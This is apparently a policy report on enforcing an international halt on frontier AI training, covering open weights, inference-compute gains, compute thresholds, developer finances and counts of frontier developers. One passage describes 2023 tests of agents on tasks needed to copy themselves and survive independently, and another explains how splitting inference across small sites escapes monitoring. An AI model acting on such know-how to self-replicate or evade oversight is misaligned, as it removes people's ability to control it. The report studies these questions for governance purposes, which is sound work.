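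A developer whose models are widely used without payment has a reason to stop giving away its best ones. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its top line of models (PyTorchKR's post on the Qwen4-Max launch, 2026). In November it sold access to the successor, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba did not mention publishing them in its announcement, though it promised to release smaller models in the series. The House chairs likewise conclude that the phase of making money from open models has begun.

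Governments are considering both limits on the spread of AI and support for open models. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. US officials debated banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would instead promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The House chairs also want an American alternative to Chinese models. If these American efforts succeed, more countries will publish strong models.

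### What a halt could do about public weights

A halt could stop new open-weight releases of leading models fairly easily, because the developers able to produce them are few and known. It would also have to ban releasing the weights of existing closed models. If it restricted only training, a company that could no longer improve its closed model might publish the weights, eliminating the delay behind the frontier within a day. Theft would have the same effect if the thief posted the weights. Announcing a halt in advance would also give its opponents time to publish.

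Under such a ban, the best public model would remain as capable as it was on the starting date, except for any improvements people could make to it. A halt that began on December 3, 2026, would have left K3.1 Pro in circulation, at a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier on Raschka's measure. No rule could keep that level of ability from anyone with the hardware to run the model. A halt can therefore restrict only abilities above that level, which rises with every release before the starting date.

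Further training is harder to control than release. A large post-training program like Moonshot's needs a cluster that inspectors could find, but small modifications do not need one. As with distillation, a cap that counts the original model's training compute would ban all fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5, even to improve a customer-support assistant. A cap that counts only new compute would let each modifier add as much as 10^24 FLOP, about 17 percent of the compute used to train K2.5.

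Limits on chips would only weakly restrict who can run the largest public models, and no such limit would stop people from running small ones. At least 19 H100s are needed to hold K3.1 Pro's 1.5 terabytes of weights in their memory, slightly more than the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. But newer chips have more memory, and a user willing to wait can keep some of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

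Authorities could also order websites to stop offering the files and cloud companies to stop running them. That would reduce ordinary commercial use, but slowly, and it would not affect private copies. The House chairs compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone carriers had to replace. They warn that removing the models once companies depend on them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That estimate covers only one country and companies that would obey the law.

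## Gains from post-training, inference compute and scaffolding

The largest training run does not always produce the best model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller network. A cap on training compute set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

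Progress at the frontier also sped up as developers put more into post-training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A developer can make a pre-trained model more capable by training it further, by letting it use more compute on each answer, or by giving it tools and other copies of itself to work with. A cap on training compute restricts only the further training, and much of that uses little enough compute to fit under the cap. Whether such a cap limits capability depends on how large these gains are and where they stop.

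### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with C FLOP and then improves its test score with some enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need C′ FLOP of training to reach the same score, then

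compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

In a 2021 experiment, researchers tested GPT-3 on school mathematics problems. A version with 6 billion weights attempted 7,500 problems, 100 times each. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of it, called the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. On new problems, the model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. This system beat a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 fine-tuned to solve the problems directly. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so on this test the verifier improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier added only about 0.05 percent to the training compute, but each answer took 200 times as much computation as writing one solution,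 because the system had to write 100 solutions and rate them all.

The table shows this case with four others from the same survey.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier that picks among 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
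| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 in mathematics and factual knowledge, none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent that tests and revises its own programs | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

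Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. But they ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have reported the tests on which each method did best. A very high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. The figure of 3,900, for example, comes from human ratings, which the training had aimed to improve. When they repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller. Their figures are better evidence that enhancements using little compute can be worth a tenfold increase in training compute than of the value of any one method.

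### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs practice problems, a way to score attempts, and enough compute to make many attempts. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates how much this training improved OpenAI's first reasoning models. It fits a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, it would have needed about nine times as much training compute as GPT-4o used.

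Other tests and pairs of models gave gains of between a factor of 1 and a factor of 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold saving in pre-training would take more than two years.

This gain combines the effects of training and longer thinking. Epoch AI separated the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer with or without extended thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or roughly threefold if the total is tenfold. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from its predecessor only in having reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

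The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. About 10 percent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph. Benchmarks favor questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that benefits is probably smaller than the share of benchmarks that do. These limits do little to make a halt easier, because some of the abilities that worry its supporters are also easy to check. A program can test whether an attempt to break into a computer system worked or whether a new training method lowered a model's loss.

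A cap that counts all training would miss the cheap early gains but catch the large reinforcement-learning programs that leading companies now run.

### More computation for each answer

A finished model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by attempting a problem many times. Extra attempts keep helping if a program can check each solution. If the system instead takes a vote among the answers, more attempts only make it more likely to return the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

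Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on earlier studies to compare the two kinds of compute. Ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

log₁₀(equivalent training compute) = log₁₀(actual training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference multiple)

The cases in Davidson and colleagues' survey fit the rule fairly well. In tests of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, a 300-million-weight model that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a 9-billion-weight model that generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much training compute, so a thousandfold increase in attempts made up for a hundredfold difference in training, which gives a coefficient of at least 0.67. The mathematics verifier gives at least 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet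 had a lower coefficient, about 0.4 to 0.5, because extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens for a roughly threefold gain.

The next table applies the rule to a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The costs assume that the model has 32 billion weights, like the larger Olmo 3, and that its ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, and the calculation assumes an H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at 35 percent of peak speed.

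| Inference multiple | Cost per answer | Equivalent training compute, coefficient 0.7 | Equivalent training compute, coefficient 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0001 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | $0.01 | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | 6×10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | $1 | 6×10^26 FLOP | 4×10^25 FLOP |

At Ord's coefficient, a model at the cap could use about a dollar of compute on an answer and perform like one trained with slightly more compute than Grok 4. Chips often run further below their peak speed when generating text, so the answer could cost several times more, but that would still be tiny compared with the roughly $800 million it would cost to rent H100s for Grok 4's training run at the same rate. At a coefficient of 0.4, the same dollar brings the model less than a tenth of the way to Grok 4's compute.

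The bottom row is also the least certain because many methods stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase. Ord expects that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it, and notes that getting past such plateaus takes considerable research. But laboratories were raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model was still improving on a set of abstract puzzles when it used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Grok 4 also reasons before it answers, so comparing training compute alone overstates the smaller model's relative performance.

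### Tools, scaffolding and teams of agents

Developing a scaffold mostly takes programming time. LATS, one of the agents in Davidson and colleagues' survey, has a model write several versions of a program, run them, comment on what went wrong and continue from the most promising one. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train. LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem. A gain equivalent to ten times the training compute for 80 times the inference compute is close to what one would expect from Ord's range, so LATS was largely an effective way to use inference compute.

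Tools can also make new tasks possible, and the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for those tasks. In one 2023 project, researchers connected GPT-4 to a web search, the manuals for laboratory equipment and a robot that handles liquids. Given a one-line request, the system could look up how to make a chemical, plan the procedure and write the code to carry it out. No amount of training compute would let a language model do this without the equipment.

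The underlying model limits what a scaffold can achieve. Small models struggled to learn to use tools. In 2023 researchers tested agents on tasks an AI system would have to perform to copy itself and survive on its own. The agents could search files for a password, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that enhancements combined for the same task overlap, so that the total gain is well below the product of the separate gains.

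Agents have improved greatly since then. According to Epoch AI, the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. METR tests each model together with its scaffold, so this does not show how much the scaffold contributed. The timing suggests that reasoning models were a major cause.

Teams of agents may also shift from relying on clever software to relying on training. In August 2025 many of them used elaborate prompts with instructions for each copy of a model, but Epoch AI expected developers to start training models to work together. If developers do, part of the gain from teams will require training compute, which can count toward a cap.

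### Computation for each use and computation spent once

Whether inference compute helps a small actor depends on how many answers it needs. Ord gives a simplified formula for the computation a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ N·D + C_post + d·N·I

For a model at GPT-4's level, Ord uses 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so the compute for answering questions exceeds the compute for pre-training only after 10 billion questions. Someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before total compute rose much, but a company that answers billions of questions would notice even a doubling of the tokens per answer.

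With a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute, the 32-billion-weight model in the table above takes about half an hour to produce each answer on one H100. The 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could produce about 750 such answers a day, while a million a day would take more than 21,000 chips. A small group looking for a flaw in one piece of software might need only 750 answers a day. A group that wanted to replace a large workforce with agents would need the larger number of chips, and five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power.

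Ord thinks heavy use of inference would make open-weight and stolen models less dangerous, because anyone who obtains the weights still has to pay for every answer. It would also slow the effects of a breakthrough. If a new model needs 100 times as much computation per task, its developer can run it on only 1 percent as many tasks at first.

Developers can also use inference compute during training, by distilling from a slower version of the same model. A model produces better answers when it uses more inference compute, and the developer can train the next model on the best of those answers. The new model then gives answers of similar quality with less inference compute.

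AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, shows how far the cycle can go. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times before choosing one. After every 25,000 games of self-play, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next round of searching stronger. After 40 days, the program with search was rated 5,185, far above the best human players, who were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

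Ord is unsure whether the method would carry over to language models from Go, which has clear rules and an undisputed winner. It might stall quickly or work only in fields like mathematics and programming. If it does work, the improvement stays in the weights, and anyone who later obtains them benefits without paying for the computation that produced it. A large inference fleet could then also produce training data, and an inspector who watched only training runs would miss this work.

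### Inference prices and the size of the fleet

As the price of running models falls, more actors can afford to have them think for longer. Estimates of how fast it is falling vary widely. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts that decline at six times the pace for computing in general. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) cites OpenAI's o3, which needed about $0.30 a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

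The rate varies widely between tests. An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data up to early 2025, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder 2024 AIME.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Using posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusting for their quality, Zhu estimates that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changed that estimate by 0.49 log points a year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

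The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at each date, while Zhu follows the market as a whole. Someone trying to get around a halt would look for the cheapest way, so Roodman's estimate is more relevant. However, small, cheap models may do worse on unfamiliar work than would be expected from their scores. A halt would also slow the decline in costs. GPT-5.6 Luna was a new model, and under a halt developers could train new models only up to the cap.

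The total capacity to run models is growing quickly too. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, Li estimates that the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory, so a new chip can improve inference by much more than it improves FLOP per second. A limit on chips that counts only FLOP, as H100-equivalents do, would therefore let owners run more agents each time they replaced old chips with newer ones.

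*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centers could reduce that number. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand for compute currently appears to be growing much faster than capacity. A lasting shortage would favor companies that own their chips over those that rent them. A halt that stopped training but not chip production would still allow the number of agents to grow.

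### What a rule could count

Researchers disagreed about the value of training-compute thresholds before reasoning models appeared. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) objected that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) agreed that thresholds are imperfect and insufficient alone, but defended them as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, with capability tests as a supplement.

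Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than their conclusions suggest, because Heim and Koessler do not expect a threshold to measure risk precisely. Their defense of thresholds works for ordinary regulation, where a model that falls below the threshold avoids some extra scrutiny. It works less well for a halt, where the threshold determines what developers may build. Hooker's objection is stronger there, because a threshold good enough for deciding whom to inspect may be too crude for deciding what to ban.

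A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 if developers kept scaling up. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts training FLOP for better algorithms, a promising alternative. To use it in a halt, inspectors would need to know the compute multiplier for each enhancement, and estimates for reasoning training range from 1 to 100.

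The simplest way to account for post-training in a compute threshold is to count the compute it uses, which existing laws do in part. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. If another company later modifies the model, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 53, also from 2025, counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

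The European one-third rule would miss some large gains. OpenAI's early reasoning training probably took less than 20 percent extra compute, so a company could add similar training to someone else's model without becoming its provider under the rule. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. But no limit on training affects prompts, most scaffolding or the compute customers use to generate answers.

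Capability tests can detect gains from any of these sources if the testers use the best enhancements available. Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time. A buffer has to allow for gains from methods that nobody has invented yet, and no one knows how large those gains will be. Finding a dangerous capability also comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

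The remaining option is to watch how people run models. *Beyond Training* (2026) sorts the proposed methods into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and says that the engineers who design them and the policy researchers who call for them rarely engage with each other's work. Ord points to a deeper difficulty. A limit on inference has to identify dangerous uses of a model that is otherwise allowed, whereas a training threshold identifies the dangerous model itself. Ord suggests a two-part threshold that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and models above about 10^24 FLOP if they were trained to benefit from long thinking. The draft agreement's cap is already at the lower number, so a halt that followed this approach would have to restrict reasoning training in even smaller models.

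Monitoring works best on large fleets. Inspectors could find the 21,000 chips that produce a million long answers a day, and could require their owner to report which models run there and whether the answers become training data. But operators can split inference among many sites much more easily than training, because separate answers do not depend on one another. The 16 chips that produce 750 answers a day would escape this kind of monitoring.

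## Why the leading group stays small

Followers can come within months of the frontier for a small fraction of what the leaders spend, yet few companies work at the frontier itself. Epoch AI identifies five developers that led in computation at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues note in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that so few frontier developers could find it easier to coordinate. This helps a halt only if the group stays small after the halt begins.

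### What the leaders spend

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. For hardware, they count only the value the chips lose during the run, because the owner can use them again. On that basis, the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final run cost $40 million. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer who couldn't rent would have to raise.

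The cost of single training runs has since grown more slowly than the trend. Had the trend held, cost would have risen 18-fold between GPT-4 and July 2026, but Poleg found a tenfold rise. Developers disclose less than they used to, so there may be larger runs that no outsider has estimated.

Total spending on computation has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it is rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The table also includes Denain and Wu's figures for two Chinese companies, but those figures cover only research and training.

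| Company and period | Spending on computation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | Research and training |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | Research and training |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Research and training |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | All uses |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | All uses |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | All uses |
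| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | Nearly $40 billion | All uses |

Anthropic spent more on computation in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, when it spent $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). About $5 billion of the quarter's spending went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

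Cottier and colleagues estimate that AI chips account for an average of 44 percent of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run. The rest of the servers account for 29 percent, the network that connects them for 17 percent, and energy for 9 percent. Hardware makes up 47 to 64 percent of the full cost of developing a model, including experiments and staff, and most of the rest is pay.

They assumed that a project's total computation, including experiments and failed runs, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu's later range of four to ten times is higher partly because it is measured in dollars rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them yields fewer FLOP. Even allowing for this difference, the older assumption now looks low.

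A company must also pay to serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with 42 percent going to computation for research and training, 28 percent to inference, and 30 percent to staff and everything else.

### How one efficiency gain moves a leader and a follower

If each dollar buys more capability every year, followers might be expected to draw level. Pilz and colleagues explain why they need not. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, the function f_h converts dollars into operations, and the function f_a converts operations into performance p:

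p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Every developer then gets both the access effect (the same performance for less money) and the performance effect (more performance for the same money).

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $10 million. Over the next year, better chips and algorithms make each dollar four times as effective, which is roughly what the earlier formula gives with *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.35. The table gives the value of each budget in this year's dollars.

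| | This year | Next year, same budgets | Next year, leader spends 3.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| Follower | $10 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Ratio | 100 | 100 | 350 |

The follower can now train a model that would have cost $40 million a year earlier, but the leader has gained just as much from falling costs. If the follower's budget never grows, it matches the leader's first model after 3.3 years, since 4^3.3 is about 100. The follower takes 4.2 years to match the leader's next model, which is trained with the larger budget.

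Actual delays are much shorter because followers raise their budgets too, and they copy published methods, distill stronger models or start from open weights. The example therefore helps explain why a leader stays ahead, but it overstates how far ahead the leader is.

Pilz and colleagues also describe when followers catch up. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending could add almost nothing. When a leader reaches that ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and smaller developers close the gap. The leader may still keep its customers through habit, low prices or links to its other products.

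### Researchers, data and power

Even a well-funded newcomer needs time to build a research team. Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3, 284 to GPT-4 and 941 to Google's Gemini Ultra, though many worked on the models only part of the time. They assumed typical yearly compensation of about $330,000, much of it in shares. Paying in shares favors companies whose shares researchers expect to rise. Large teams also find many new methods first. The leaders keep some of these methods secret, and some are useful only in large training runs.

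Popular products bring in money and information about what users want. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Competitors can probably catch up in data more easily than in revenue, because distillation can transfer some of what a model learned from its users.

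Electricity limits how fast even a rich company can grow. A company that starts with an empty field can wait years for a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack therefore leased a total of 1.43 gigawatts at five sites that developers had already begun to prepare, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). This barrier applies only at the frontier, because a cluster the size of DeepSeek's needs far less power.

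### Who can borrow enough

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Almost no company has that much to spare, so the leaders borrow, and lenders give better terms to firms that already have powerful partners.

Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly all the money to debt that Anthropic did not take on directly. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from every chip sold, covers most of the lenders' losses.

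Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion, the largest portion that Broadcom protected, and demanded 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion it did not protect. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders also get their money back first. But a borrower paying the higher rate on $24 billion would owe another $660 million a year in interest, about three times what Z.ai spent on all its research computation.

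Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier growth. The Information instead argues that capital has replaced computation as the main bottleneck. Events in the autumn support each view for a different company. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion before Anthropic's stock market debut, and some large investors pressed for a lower valuation (The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*). Anthropic still raised $93.5 billion, more than any company before it. Its shares then fell about 10 percent in a day, to just above the offer price (Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026).

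OpenAI had more trouble. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company cut a funding target from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December, after an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter. KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* reports that other technology companies had already postponed their listings, leaving Anthropic's as the only large one of the season.

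Private funding had begun to shrink before the worst of the sell-off. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which compiles Crunchbase data, shows it falling from $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $102 billion in the third. A few very large deals can swing a quarterly total, and even $102 billion is nearly half of what investors provided in all of 2025. Still, a shortage of money seems to hurt weaker borrowers first, which would make the leading group smaller.

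### Firms that joined and firms that dropped out

Competing at the frontier has become far more expensive. Anthropic did so in 2023 with $433 million of computation a year, and its current rate is about 90 times that.

xAI entered by spending heavily on hardware. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and two years later it trained Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run. That did not secure its position. Epoch AI thinks it was probably fifth in computation in late 2025, and SpaceX now rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals.

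Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build its own frontier models, but it stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Later that year Google hired back the founders of Character.AI, which then relied more on other companies' models. In both cases a larger company gained scarce researchers without buying the firm, and the number of independent contenders fell.

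The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $200 million or less on a year's research computation, a few percent of what OpenAI had spent in 2024. That was enough to compete among the leading open-weight developers, but not to lead the whole field. Setting the frontier is therefore expensive, while trailing it by several months costs far less. A halt must bind the trailing companies as well as the leaders if its cap is below what the trailing companies can reach.

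### Which barriers would last under a halt

The rising cost of frontier AI keeps the leading group small only while the frontier advances. A cap on capability would act like the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe, except that it would be imposed by law.

In the worked example, suppose the cap is set at the level of the leader's $1 billion model. A follower with a constant $10 million budget could reach it in 3.3 years at the old rate of progress. If the halt slowed algorithmic progress to *a* = 1.5 while chips kept improving at *h* = 1.35, the follower would need 6.5 years. If chips also stopped improving, it would need about 11 years. So a halt that also restricts research and chip production would preserve much more of the financial barrier than one that only stops large training runs.

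A low cap on computation would immediately remove the leaders' financial advantage in training. Under the draft agreement's cap, a company with $40 billion could not legally buy a larger training run than a laboratory with $1.6 million. The leaders would keep their unpublished methods, their data and their inference chips, but all of these would lose value as methods leaked and older hardware spread.

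Researchers would also have less reason to stay with the leaders, which could no longer offer them larger experiments. Shares priced for rapid growth would probably fall too. Some researchers would move to permitted work, but others might take their knowledge to a government or company outside the agreement. The draft agreement's limits on research would make such work illegal in member states, but researchers would still know how to do it.

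The debts could cause a more immediate problem. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computation and infrastructure, against $147 billion of cash and available credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. A halt would forbid much of that acceleration. If Anthropic then stopped paying its largest lease, Broadcom could take it over or arrange for the chips to be sold. The halt's enforcers would need to control that sale, because an open auction would move more than a gigawatt of hardware from one well-known company to whoever bid for it.

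A fall in investment without a halt could have a similar but milder effect. The leaders now pay extra for computation at short notice because demand exceeds supply. If they cut their orders, rental prices would probably drop, and a smaller developer could afford a larger training run. The slump could therefore leave fewer companies advancing the frontier but more able to reach a level just behind it.

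## How many actors there are and how fast the number grows

The number of developers a halt must bind depends on where it caps training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify a cap. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25, and the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre both set the limit at 10^27. Grok 4's training run, still the largest Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, used half that much compute. As far as the public record shows, a cap of 10^27 would not yet have stopped anyone, but DeepSeek and many smaller developers have already exceeded 10^24.

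The table counts developers in four ways. The first three counts use Epoch AI's data, and the last is a rough estimate from several sources.

| Definition | Developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | 12 | Mid-2025 |
| Trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Mid-2025 |
| Came within a factor of ten of the largest run | 5 | Mid-2025 |
| Have a model within one year of the best | 8 to 15 | December 2026 |

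### Developers above a fixed amount of compute

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States; Z.ai, ByteDance and Huawei in China; Mistral in France; and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

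Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Grok 4 came out soon afterwards, bringing the total to three models, still from only two developers.

More developers have probably passed 10^26 FLOP since then. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Even the smallest of these fleets could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than six days at 35 percent of peak speed. But the companies now publish so little about their training runs that outsiders can't confirm which of them have passed 10^26.

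The number of models grows faster than the number of developers because a company that can train one large model usually trains several. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on the list. At the end of 2023, only four of the listed models existed, and they came from three developers (OpenAI, Google and Inflection). Over the next 18 months, the number of models grew about eightfold (4.1-fold a year) and the number of developers fourfold (2.5-fold a year). The growth in developers matters more because a halt has to bind developers. However, that rate is calculated from a starting count of only three companies, and the count is cumulative, so it can never fall. Inflection is still included although it stopped competing at the frontier in 2024.

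Epoch AI can count only models that someone has made public, so a secret government project would not appear. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately. It found 22 models that it thinks were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, and six of the 12 developers have no model on the list estimated above 3×10^25 FLOP. The true number of developers in mid-2025 could therefore have been nearer six, or above 12 if some of the 22 uncertain models qualified.

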